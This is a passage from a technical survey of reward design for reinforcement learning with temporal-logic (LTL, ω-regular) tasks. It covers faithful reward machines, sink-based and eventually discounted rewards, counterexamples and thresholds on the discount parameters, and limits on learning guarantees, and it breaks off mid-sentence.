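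If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, only a does the task, so a step in the state with c must earn more than a step of b at the start. If both probabilities are slightly lower, repeating b makes the agent see c infinitely often with probability 1, while a sometimes fails. But detours are so rare that even a large reward for each one barely raises the average, so a still earns more. With a reward of 1 for each c, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.99, the averages are 0.9 for a and about 0.01 for b. Unlike the petrol-station proof, this proof works only if the designer must choose the reward before learning the probabilities.

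### Why labels are not enough

Memory is not enough if the machine reads only labels. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine has a limit-average reward faithful to "b infinitely often" in every environment. Suppose such a machine existed, with rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Call a cycle of machine states *positive* if the machine goes round it when b is true at every step, and *negative* if it goes round when b is never true. In an environment where the agent chooses between a positive and a negative cycle, only the positive one does the task. Every positive cycle must therefore have a higher average reward than every negative cycle. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0.
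2. Take a part of the machine that it can never leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. If no b occurs, the machine must eventually repeat a state there, which gives a negative cycle. From that state, a single b followed by suitable labels brings the machine back to the same state.
3. Now consider a sequence of labels that takes the machine round the negative cycle m times, then makes one excursion with a b, and repeats this for ever. It contains infinitely many b's. But if m is large, its average reward is at most ε/2 above that of the negative cycle, so it is at least ε/2 below that of every positive cycle.
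4. Finally, give the agent two actions. The first leads with probability p to a positive cycle and otherwise to a dead end without b. The second leads to the sequence from step 3. If p is close enough to 1, the first action earns more, although only the second is certain to do the task.

A machine that gives 1 for each b fails because a b every hundred steps yields an average of only 0.01. The designer could extend the reward to the hundred steps after each b, but the machine would still fail in an environment where the b's are 10,000 steps apart. Adding states lengthens the gaps a machine can handle, but some environment always has longer ones.

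The theorem concerns a single machine that has to work in every environment. Alur and colleagues did not rule out machines tailored to each environment's states and actions, and Le and colleagues resolved that case.

### Rewarding the agent for settling in a component

Le and colleagues first suppose that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then build the graph of the product MDP and find its end components. Almost surely, a run that satisfies the task ends up in an accepting end component, so an obvious idea is to give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in one.

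This idea fails because an agent can stay in an accepting component forever without doing the task. Suppose a guard has to visit a gate infinitely often. At the hut, the guard can rest and stay there, or walk to the gate. At the gate, it can only walk back. The hut and the gate together form an accepting component, so a guard that rests forever would receive the maximum reward.

Le and colleagues therefore use *accepting simple end components*, which permit exactly one action in each state. An agent that stays in such a component has no other choices, so it visits every state there infinitely often with probability 1 and thereby satisfies the task. In the guard's world, the only such component consists of walking in both places.

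Every accepting component contains a simple one, meaning one with a single permitted action in each state. If a state has two or more permitted actions, we can choose one that begins a path to an accepting state without returning to the state we started from. We then remove another of the permitted actions, along with any states the agent can no longer reach. This leaves a smaller accepting component, and repeating the procedure eventually produces a simple one.

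The designer now lists enough accepting simple components to cover every state that lies in one. If a state belongs to several components on the list, the first of them determines the prescribed action. Following these actions can move the agent to a component earlier on the list but never to a later one, so it eventually settles. The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and has one extra state, written ⊥, with these rules:

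- A step earns 1 if it starts in a covered state and the machine is not in ⊥. All other steps earn 0.
- If the agent is in a covered state and takes any action other than the prescribed one, the machine moves to ⊥ and stays there for ever.

In the petrol-station product, the only accepting simple component is (road, q₁) with waiting. The agent earns nothing until it has visited the station and returned to the road. It then earns 1 per step while it waits, but if it drives again, it earns nothing from then on. This reward is the same as in the machine that counts visits, except on a few single steps, which don't affect the limit average.

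A milder punishment for departing can reward failure. Kazemi and colleagues have a limit-average machine for absolute liveness tasks that lets the agent reset the automaton for a fixed penalty and continue earning rewards. Suppose the task is to eventually stay in one place forever. In a variant of one of their examples, the agent stays for one step, leaves and resets, then stays for two steps before doing so again, and so on. The penalties become rarer, so the limit average is 1, the same as for an agent that never leaves, even though this agent never settles. Kazemi and colleagues prove their guarantee only for memoryless policies on the product, and the penalty must exceed a threshold that depends on the environment. Under the rule of Le and colleagues, the same agent has a limit average of 0.

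### Two inequalities

Write Avg(π) for the limit-average reward of a policy π, and Sat(π) for its satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues prove that

1. for every policy π, Avg(π) ≤ Sat(π), and
2. for every policy π, there is a policy π′ with Sat(π) ≤ Avg(π′).

For the first inequality, every run has a limit average of either 0 or 1. The average is 0 if the agent never enters a covered state, because it earns nothing, or if it enters one and later departs from a prescribed action, because it earns only finitely many rewards. Otherwise, the agent earns 1 at every step from some point on, so the average is 1. Avg(π) is therefore the probability that the agent enters a covered state and follows the prescribed actions for ever. An agent that does this satisfies the task with probability 1.

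For the second inequality, let π′ copy π until the agent enters a covered state, and then follow the prescribed actions. A run that satisfies the task almost surely visits every state of some accepting component infinitely often. That component contains a simple accepting component, so the run enters a covered state. Hence π′ earns a limit average of 1 with at least the probability that π satisfies the task.

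Together, the inequalities imply inclusion. Let v be the highest possible satisfaction probability. The first inequality implies that no policy earns more than v, and the second implies that some policy earns at least v, so the best possible reward is v. A policy that earns v has a satisfaction probability of at least v by the first inequality, so it is optimal for the task.

Robustness follows in the same way. A policy with a limit average of at least v − ε satisfies the task with probability at least v − ε. For example, if the best possible value v is 0.9, a policy with a limit average of 0.89 satisfies the task with probability at least 0.89. The definition of robustness allows the reward tolerance to depend on the transition probabilities and to be far smaller than ε, but here it is ε in every environment.

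Like the trivial reward for copying an optimal policy, the machine prescribes actions. But finding an optimal policy requires the transition probabilities. Inside an accepting simple component, success is certain whatever the nonzero probabilities are, so the designer can prescribe actions there without knowing them. The learner still has to learn how best to reach such a component. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) divides the problem similarly. The set of states from which an agent can succeed almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible, so the core of every ω-regular task is to reach this set with the highest probability.

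### When the possible transitions are unknown

A faithful reward must not depend even on which transitions are possible. Le and colleagues solve this by letting the machine record every transition of the product that has occurred so far. The machine's state consists of the automaton's state q, the set E of recorded transitions, and an on/off flag. E starts empty and the flag starts on.

The designer chooses a list of accepting simple components in advance for every conceivable set E, as if E contained all possible transitions. The current E determines which list applies.

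- A step earns 1 if the flag is on and the step starts in a state that the current list covers. Otherwise it earns 0.
- The flag goes off if the agent departs from the prescribed action in a covered state by way of a transition that is already in E.
- Every new transition joins E and turns the flag back on.

The table follows an agent in the petrol-station world that waits once, visits the station, comes back and then waits for ever.

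| Step | Product state | Action | Is the transition new? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (road, q₀) | wait | yes | 0 |
| 2 | (road, q₀) | drive | yes | 0 |
| 3 | (station, q₁) | drive | yes | 0 |
| 4 | (road, q₁) | wait | yes | 0 |
| 5 and later | (road, q₁) | wait | no | 1 |

After step 1, E contains a component, waiting at (road, q₀), but it is not accepting. Step 4 adds the first accepting component. The agent then earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its limit average is 1. If it later drives to the station again, the automaton moves to q₂, from which it can reach no accepting component, and all further rewards are 0.

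The list can be wrong for a while. Suppose a robot has to settle in a certain spot but has a 0.001 chance of slipping into a pit at each step there. After one uneventful step, staying in the spot looks like an accepting component, because E contains no transition that leads out. The robot then earns 1 per step for about a thousand steps on average. When it slips, that transition is added to E, staying no longer counts as a component, and the rewards stop. The limit average is 0, which is correct for a run that ends in the pit.

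These mistaken rewards are harmless only because they don't affect a limit average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the robot would earn about 99% as much at the slippery spot as at a spot where it can stay forever.

The flag must turn back on after each discovery because a new transition can change the components, and with them the prescribed actions. An agent that departed from an earlier prescription may therefore have done nothing wrong. The product has finitely many transitions, so discoveries eventually stop on every run. After that, E and the list stay the same, and the flag can turn off at most once more.

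Both inequalities still hold, but each needs an extra argument. For the first, suppose a run has a limit average of 1. From some point on, the agent stays in a component that is accepting according to E, and it takes every prescribed action there infinitely often. With probability 1, every possible outcome of these actions therefore occurs eventually. If an outcome led out of the component, E would contain it. So the component is genuine, and the run satisfies the task. This holds even if other parts of the environment remain unexplored.

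For the second inequality, π′ copies π until the agent enters a state in a genuine accepting simple component. From then on, it takes only the actions that the true list prescribes. The agent has not been in any such state before, so its first step there is new and the flag is on. It takes only one action in each of these states, so E never contains an alternative that the machine could prescribe instead. Once the agent has seen all the transitions of the component where it settles, it earns 1 per step forever. The policy π′ depends on the true transitions, which neither the designer nor the learner knows, but the proof only requires that π′ exists.

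### Successful policies that earn nothing

For some policies, the reward can differ from the satisfaction probability. Suppose the guard rests for one step after every round trip to the gate. It visits the gate infinitely often, so it satisfies the task with certainty. But resting is not the prescribed action. After the first round trip and rest, the guard has no transitions left to discover, so its next rest turns the flag off for good.

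| The guard's policy | Satisfaction probability | Limit-average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at every step | 1 | 1 |
| Rest for one step after every round trip | 1 | 0 |
| Walk for ever with probability 0.1, otherwise rest for ever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third policy earns more than the second, although the second is ten times as likely to succeed. The reward therefore satisfies inclusion and robustness but does not rank policies correctly. The first inequality guarantees that a high limit average means a high satisfaction probability, but a policy that never fails may still have a low limit average.

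The designer also loses some freedom. The task permits a guard to rest now and then, which may save energy, but the machine gives no reward to any policy that does so. The designer's choice of simple components determines which good policies remain optimal for the reward, and the task provides no basis for preferring one choice to another.

### Why the result about labels still stands

Alur and colleagues showed that no single machine that reads only labels works for the task "b infinitely often" in every environment. The result of Le and colleagues is compatible with this because their machine reads states and actions, and the designer builds a different one for each set of states and actions.

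In the environment that defeats label-only machines, one action probably leads to a place where b is true at every step, and the other certainly leads to a long loop on which b is rare. Between occurrences of b, the labels on the loop are the same as those in a dead end. But a machine that reads states can record the whole loop as the agent goes round it. The loop is an accepting simple component, so after the first round every step on it earns 1, however rarely b occurs. The second action then has a limit average of 1, while the first has a limit average of p, its probability of success.

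However, the designer can no longer reuse the machine in other buildings, because this construction needs the layout's states and actions as inputs. By contrast, a two-state machine for "reach the goal" works in any building whose goal carries the right label.

### Size and scope

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine has only one more state than the automaton. It is unclear whether one can find, in polynomial time, components that cover every state lying in a simple component, so Le and colleagues also give a variant. In the variant, known graph algorithms quickly find the largest accepting components, and the designer picks one simple component inside each. The agent earns nothing until it reaches the chosen simple component, but it can get there with probability 1 from anywhere in the larger component, so the second inequality still holds.

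Without this knowledge, the machine may be exponentially larger, because it needs a separate state for every possible set E. The petrol-station world has three pairs of a place and an action, two conceivable next places and three automaton states, so 18 transitions are conceivable. The full machine has 3 · 2 · 2¹⁸ states, or about 1.6 million, compared with four if the designer knows which transitions are possible. A program can avoid writing out the whole machine by storing the current E and computing the components as needed. But a standard learner treats each pair of an environment state and a machine state as separate, so it may have to learn what to do in the same place again for each E it meets.

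The result covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always observes the current state. The machine needs both conditions to record transitions properly. A robot that navigates by camera may never see the same image twice, so every step would count as a new transition and the list of components would keep changing. If two rooms look identical, the machine cannot determine which room a transition belongs to. Palasamudram and colleagues note that Le and colleagues did not implement their approach, so its practical value is untested.

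### Which open problems this settles

The first of four open problems that Alur and colleagues listed at the end of their analysis is whether some translation from LTL to limit-average reward machines preserves optimality. Le and colleagues constructed one that does, though it uses a slightly broader kind of machine. In the definition of Alur and colleagues, the machine's next state may depend only on its current state and the environment's next state. Le and colleagues also let it depend on the action.

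The second problem is the same question for reductions that may also change the environment, with either limit-average or discounted rewards. Le and colleagues do not discuss it, but their result also resolves it. Running the machine alongside the environment gives an ordinary limit-average reward on the enlarged MDP, and reductions of this kind may take actions into account.

The third problem concerns robust reductions to discounted rewards in which one step of the altered environment may take an unbounded number of steps in the original. The construction doesn't address this problem, because the machine's early mistakes are harmless only under limit averages. The fourth problem is to find an algorithm that learns optimal policies for LTL tasks in the limit. Le and colleagues obtain one by combining their translation with a new convergence proof for limit-average rewards.

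## How close do rewards with an adjustable parameter come to faithfulness?

The faithful reward machine of Le and colleagues may have to keep track of every transition the agent has seen. Researchers who train agents on LTL tasks usually use a simpler reward. They run the task's automaton beside the environment and reward the agent for each *acceptance*, meaning each time the automaton passes through an accepting state or transition. They also push a parameter, such as a discount factor, towards a limit. The first such rewards were wrong even in the limit. Later ones are right once the parameter passes a threshold, but the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities P.

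### Rewarding good states and penalising bad ones

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) made the first proposal in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They translate the formula into a deterministic automaton with a Rabin condition. The condition consists of pairs, each listing good states that should recur forever and bad states that should stop appearing. Each pair gets its own reward function, which is positive in good states, negative in bad states and 0 elsewhere. The learner finds an optimal policy for each discounted reward, then checks whether any of these policies does the task with probability 1.

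Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that this works whenever some policy succeeds almost surely. For at least one pair, a discount factor close enough to 1 was supposed to make the agent keep returning to the good states, and a large enough penalty was supposed to make it eventually stop visiting the bad ones. Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with two counterexamples.

In the first, four cells form a square. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are homes, and the opposite corner is forbidden. At each step the agent can rest or go. Going moves it to the next cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the next cell in its column. The task is to settle in either home without entering the forbidden corner. Going once and then resting forever always succeeds. But each Rabin pair covers only one home, and its reward treats the other home as bad. An agent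 that lands in the other home therefore goes again and risks entering the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, the optimal policy for either reward reaches the home its pair covers with probability 2/3 and the forbidden corner with probability 1/3.

The second counterexample needs only one pair, with no bad states, so the reward is a fixed positive amount for each acceptance. One action leads to a loop in which the automaton accepts at every other step. Another leads with probability p to acceptance at every step, and otherwise to failure. With a reward of 1 per acceptance, the limit average is 1/2 for the first action and p for the second. If p is 0.6, an agent that maximises the average takes the second action and fails 40% of the time, although the first action never fails.

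Discounting doesn't help. Counting from the first acceptance, the certain loop earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and the gamble earns p/(1 − γ). The gamble wins if

p > 1 / (1 + γ)

For γ = 0.9 this means any p above 0.526, and as γ approaches 1 the boundary falls to 0.5. Raising the discount factor, which was supposed to guarantee success, makes the gamble attractive in more environments. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use the same example to motivate their own scheme. (They put the boundary at 1/2 for every γ, which is correct only in the limit.)

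The reward again favours accepting often over accepting with certainty. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, mention a second flawed proposal, by Hasanbeig and others, which switched to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton but kept the reward and discount factor constant.

### A sink that pays for acceptance only once

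Hahn and colleagues also use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no bad states and no pairs to choose between. They add a *sink*, a state that the agent never leaves, and pick a number ζ between 0 and 1. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its original destinations are multiplied by ζ. The agent earns 1 per step in the sink and 0 everywhere else, so its limit-average reward is the probability that it reaches the sink. A simulator can make these changes without knowing P by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition.

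An agent avoids the sink through k acceptances with probability ζᵏ, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. So if the automaton accepts infinitely often, the agent reaches the sink with probability 1, however long the gaps between acceptances. In the second counterexample, the certain loop is now worth 1 and the gamble is worth p, as they should be.

The remaining error comes from runs that pass through some acceptances but fail later, because each acceptance gives the agent an undeserved chance of reaching the sink. The proof by Hahn and colleagues shows how close ζ must be to 1 for this error to be harmless.

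Under a deterministic memoryless policy on the product, the agent eventually settles, with probability 1, in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Let a be the policy's satisfaction probability, s its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of acceptances before the agent settles.

1. A run that satisfies the task has infinitely many acceptances, so it reaches the sink with probability 1. Hence s ≥ a.
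2. A run that fails has no acceptances after it settles. If it has k acceptances before that, it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaged over all runs, this adds at most (1 − ζ) · f, so s ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.
3. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let f_max be the largest value of f among them, and let δ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the second highest.
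4. Suppose that (1 − ζ) · f_max < δ. A policy that is not optimal for the task then reaches the sink with a probability below a + δ, which is at most the highest satisfaction probability. An optimal policy reaches the sink with at least that probability, so no suboptimal policy can maximise the reward.

For example, suppose one action leads through 20 acceptances to a dead end, and another leads with probability 0.15 to a place where the automaton accepts forever and otherwise straight to a dead end. Here f_max is 20 and δ is 0.15, so any ζ above 0.9925 is safe. At ζ = 0.99, the first action is worth 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18 and the second is worth 0.15, so the learner chooses the action that is certain to fail. At ζ = 0.999, the first action is worth only about 0.02, so the learner correctly chooses the second.

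In two cases, the designer can use any ζ. The first is when some policy does the task with certainty. That policy has value 1, and a memoryless policy that can fail has a value below 1 because it has some chance of failing before it reaches the sink. The second is the task "reach a goal". A run that has accepted once has succeeded, so a failed run has no acceptances and the reward equals the satisfaction probability.

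### A test with misleading acceptances

Hahn and colleagues built a model called "deferred" to see how ζ matters in practice. It has 41 states and one real decision. Action a leads through a chain of states with acceptances all along it, then into a part of the model that has none. Action b leads through a chain without acceptances to a part where the automaton accepts forever. Since b is certain to succeed, every ζ should work in theory.

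They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Each training run had 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and each data point was the average of five runs. When ζ was low, the two actions received practically the same estimate, so the software chose between them at random and the satisfaction probability was 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for action a kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

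The low-ζ failures occur because a learner that works from samples can't reliably tell values very close to 1 from 1 itself. With ζ = 0.5, for example, a chain of twenty acceptances is worth 1 − 0.5²⁰, or about 0.999999. So a designer who knows that the task can be done with certainty still has a reason to choose a high ζ.

Hahn and colleagues tested their learner on 21 small models, and a model checker with full access to P confirmed the probabilities it found. This is good evidence that the method can be made to work. But in 19 of the 21 models, the best policy succeeds with certainty, so the tests are weak evidence about how hard it is to get above the threshold when the best policy sometimes fails.

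### Two discount factors

With a ζ close to 1, the agent rarely reaches the sink, so it seldom sees a reward. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward each acceptance directly and use two discount factors, γ_B in accepting states and γ elsewhere:

| State | Reward R | Discount Γ |
|---|---|---|
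| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Not accepting | 0 | γ |

The total for a run s₀s₁s₂… is

R(s₀) + Γ(s₀) · R(s₁) + Γ(s₀) · Γ(s₁) · R(s₂) + …

If γ were 1, a run with k acceptances would earn 1 − γ_Bᵏ, just as in the sink scheme with ζ = γ_B. But Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1, so the agent also loses value while it waits. Suppose it goes round a loop with one accepting state and n other states. Starting from the accepting state, the loop is worth

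(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ)

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, a loop with n = 9 has a value of 0.99, but a loop with n = 999 has a value of only 0.50. A patrol that is certain to continue forever but takes a thousand steps per round would therefore lose to a gamble with a 60% chance of reaching a loop that accepts at every step. This is the same fault as before, but it appears only when the rounds are much longer.

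To remove it in the limit, γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does:

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1

Setting γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) would be enough. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every memoryless policy then converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. Once every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, a policy that maximises the reward is optimal for the task. This gives a threshold for γ, but the threshold depends on d, the number of passing acceptances and the lengths of the loops, all of which depend on P.

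Their two experiments succeeded. In one, a robot in a grid world moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways. It had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one, and it learned to avoid the shortest route, which carried a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. In the other, a robot went back and forth between a baby and a charger and had to notify an adult if the baby woke up. The product had 940 states. Both environments are small, and neither is a demanding test of the discount factors.

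### Discounting only when a reward arrives

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* drops the second discount factor. The first acceptance earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ², and so on, and waiting costs nothing. A run with n acceptances earns

1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζ)

Multiplying this by 1 − ζ gives the probability that the run would have reached the sink. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies and the same threshold, but the agent now gets a reward at every acceptance instead of waiting for a rare jump to the sink.

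Voloshin, Verma and Yue arrive at the same formula under the name *eventual discounting*, and they give a bound on what the agent can lose. If a policy maximises the reward with discount factor γ, its satisfaction probability is below the best possible by at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O

where O is the largest expected number of acceptances on failed runs that any policy under consideration has. With O = 20 and γ = 0.999, the loss is at most 0.04. (Their own inequalities give the bound without the factor of 2.) This is more useful than a bare threshold, because a designer who can estimate O knows how bad the result can be.

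However, O depends on P and may be infinite. For example, if a patrolling agent takes a fatal action with probability q in each round, it completes about 1/q rounds before it fails, and q can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues point out that O is finite if there are finitely many policies, and that a computer with finite precision can only represent finitely many. I don't find this very reassuring, since O can be finite and still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

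They also argue that when eventual discounting picks a wrong policy, that policy is hard to tell from a successful one. We can make this more precise with a random quota that equals 1 with probability 1 − ζ, 2 with probability ζ(1 − ζ), 3 with probability ζ²(1 − ζ), and so on. A run with n acceptances meets the quota with probability 1 − ζⁿ, which is also the run's value in the sink scheme. The reward is therefore exactly right, whatever P is, for a slightly different task in which the automaton has to accept a random number of times. The average number is 1/(1 − ζ), or a thousand when ζ = 0.999. A designer can choose ζ on this basis and ignore the threshold if it is enough for the robot to patrol for several thousand rounds, but not if the robot must never leave a safe area.

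Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, use eventual discounting for agents that must do a task and also collect an ordinary reward, such as saving energy. They maximise the ordinary reward plus λ times the task reward. The task takes priority if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε · (1 − γ))

where R_max and R_min are the limits of the ordinary reward, γ is its discount factor, and ε is a gap in task reward between the best policies and all others. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, λ has to exceed 10,000. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the designer often doesn't know whether there is such a gap, so they tune λ by hand. If policies may choose actions at random, there is usually no gap at all, because a policy can make a mistake with a probability as small as one likes.

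### Computing the parameters from what the designer knows

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise earlier work for proving that good parameters exist without showing how to choose them. Their scheme adds a counter of acceptances so far, capped at K. The reward for an acceptance can depend on the counter but never exceeds a limit U. The discount is 1 − r after an acceptance that earns r, and γ otherwise. In their experiments, the reward grows in proportion to the counter, so the first few acceptances earn little.

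They give explicit formulas for both parameters:

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D)

C is the expected number of acceptances before the agent settles in failure. D is the expected number of non-accepting states it visits before it settles in success, and N is the expected number of steps between acceptances after that. In the main example, C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

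These formulas are not enough as stated, because they omit the gap δ between the best policy and the next best. In the example with 20 passing acceptances, C is 20 and U is 0.05. If every acceptance earns U, the action that leads to certain failure is worth 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, and the action that succeeds with probability 0.15 is worth at most 0.15.

C, D and N also depend on P. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding C and D by |S|/p_min, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. This bound can fail when the agent can return to an earlier state. For example, an environment could have ten states in a row, followed by a dead end. At each step the agent moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first state, which is accepting. It visits that state 1/0.5¹⁰ = 1,024 times on average before it reaches the dead end, but the bound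 is 11/0.5 = 22.

They used a model checker to compute the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies, so their experiments are still informative. In their main example, agents failed to find the optimal policy when U was 0.5 or γ was 0.9. Values more cautious than the default, U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm. So in a small environment a designer can choose cautious values. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, which restates the scheme, notes that its assumption about the environment is common in this literature, and that guarantees for continuous states and actions are still an open problem.

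### When the equation for the values has several solutions

Most learning algorithms look for values that satisfy the *Bellman equation* rather than adding up rewards over infinite runs. The equation sets the value of a state equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If every discount factor is below 1, only the true values satisfy it. But eventual discounting uses a discount factor of 1 outside accepting states, and Xuan and colleagues show that the equation may then have many solutions.

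Their example has three states. From the first, action α leads to an accepting state and action β to a state that is not accepting, and the agent stays for ever wherever it lands. For the two final states, the equation is

V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V(accepting)

V(other) = V(other)

The first equation forces V(accepting) to be 1, but any number satisfies the second. The true value of the other state is 0, because the agent never earns any reward there, but 2 also satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that settles on 2 recommends β.

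The reward's optimal policy still takes α, but a learning algorithm can fail to find it. Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that this can happen without discounting, and gave it as a reason to keep γ below 1. For example, if Q-learning for the sink scheme starts with an estimate of 1 for every state, it never lowers any of them. Xuan and colleagues found that several later schemes nevertheless allow γ = 1, including those of Voloshin and colleagues and of Shao and Kwiatkowska. Shao and Kwiatkowska used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which avoids the problem.

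Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the value is fixed at 0 in every group of states where the agent can settle without any further acceptances. To apply this directly, the designer has to know which transitions are possible in order to identify these groups. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, found that it is easier to start all estimates at 0. The estimates in these groups then stay at 0, and repeated use of the equation converges to the true values of a given policy.

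Convergence may be slow. Let p_min again be the smallest nonzero transition probability, and let n be the number of non-accepting states outside the hopeless groups. Xuan and Wang prove that every n + 1 updates shrink the bound on the error by a factor of

1 − (1 − γ_B) · p_minⁿ

With γ_B = 0.99, p_min = 0.1 and n = 5, halving the bound takes about 42 million updates. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the guarantee again depends on P. It also requires exact expected values, which a learner that only has samples cannot compute.

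### Why nobody can certify a parameter in advance

The theorem of Alur and colleagues rules out a fixed discount factor below 1 at every step, but it doesn't cover the sink scheme, where waiting carries no penalty. For that scheme, the robot at the slippery spot again serves as the example. If it has probability x of slipping into the pit at each step, it is certain to fail for every x above 0. The table shows the probability that it reaches the sink before the pit.

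| Chance of slipping per step | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Each column gets worse further down. Whatever ζ the designer picks, some x makes the slippery spot worth nearly 1, so the robot prefers it to a spot where it has a 90% chance of staying forever. With a limit average, the rewards from before the slip would not matter, but a robot that has reached the sink keeps its reward permanently, and we never learn whether it would have slipped later.

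Policies with memory cause a further problem that no choice of ζ can fix. The guard who must keep visiting a gate forever could instead visit it k times and then rest forever. He would reach the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows, but he would satisfy the task with probability 0. The reward is therefore not robust in the sense of Alur and colleagues, even in an environment where the optimal policies are right for every ζ.

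A designer who knows only |S| and p_min cannot be sure of getting an exactly optimal policy. This knowledge does not give a lower bound on the gap δ, because two actions can succeed with probabilities as close as 0.6 and 0.5999999. The designer can still get a near-optimal policy in principle. From any state, some path of at most |S| steps leads to a group where the agent settles, with a probability of at least p_min to the power |S|. Hence f_max is at most |S| divided by that power, and a deterministic memoryless policy that maximises the reward loses at most (1 − ζ) · f_max. But for a product with 20 states and p_min = 0.1, keeping the loss below 0.01 by this bound requires 1 − ζ to be about 5 · 10⁻²⁴, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds such a ζ to 1.

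The designer can also keep raising the parameter during training. Palasamudram and colleagues describe the learning algorithm of Le and colleagues as solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. The discount factors eventually pass the threshold in every environment, but the designer can't tell when without knowing P.

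## Does a faithful reward guarantee that a learner finds an optimal policy?

Even with a faithful reward, the optimal policies depend on the transition probabilities P, which a learner knows only through samples. For most tasks, we cannot compute in advance a number of samples that will be enough to find even a nearly optimal policy. This is true of every learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses.

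### Small errors in the probabilities

The three-state environment that rules out robust reductions from safety to discounted rewards also shows why learning is hard. Action a₁ keeps the agent in its safe starting state with probability 1 − δ, and action a₂ takes it to a permanently safe state with probability δ. Otherwise, each action leads to danger. The table gives the probability of staying safe for ever.

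| Policy | If δ = 0 | If δ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Take a₂ at once | 0 | δ |

The optimal policy for δ = 0 is certain to fail whenever δ > 0, and vice versa. But mistaking δ = 0 for a small positive δ is much worse than the reverse. If δ is really 0.001, an agent that always takes a₁ gives up only a 0.001 chance of safety. If δ is really 0 and the learner estimates it at 0.001, the agent takes a₂ and goes straight into danger when it could have stayed safe for ever.

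Discounted rewards are much less sensitive. With a reward of 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.9, always taking a₁ earns 10 if δ is 0 and about 9.91 if δ is 0.001. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved that, for discounted rewards, an optimal policy for a slightly wrong model is nearly optimal in the true environment. Alur and colleagues call an objective with this property robust, but we call it *stable* here to avoid confusion with robust reductions.

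A limit-average reward can equal the probability of staying safe. Since safety is not stable, limit averages are not stable either. Alur and colleagues proved that no step-wise reduction from safety to a stable objective with an optimal policy can be robust. Their theorem applies to every stable objective, not just discounted rewards. It still holds if each step of the altered environment may take several steps in the original, as long as their number is bounded.

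### Environments that look alike

Under a PAC guarantee, the learner must have an ε-optimal policy after N samples with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of failure. N depends only on what the learner knows: the numbers of states and actions, the task, ε and δ.

Yang and colleagues use two environments to show why no such N exists for "reach the dock". A robot stands at a closed gate and can press a left or a right button. Each press opens the gate with probability p. In one environment, the robot reaches the dock if it pressed left and falls into a pit if it pressed right. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Always pressing the correct button gets the robot to the dock with probability 1.

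Until the gate has opened once, the samples from the two environments look exactly the same. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the dock in the two environments add up to 1, because each opening of the gate leads to the dock in exactly one of them. So no policy can be ε-optimal in both if ε is below 1/2, and a learner that has not seen the gate open is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. The probability that N samples include no opening is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If the learner may fail with probability at most c, then

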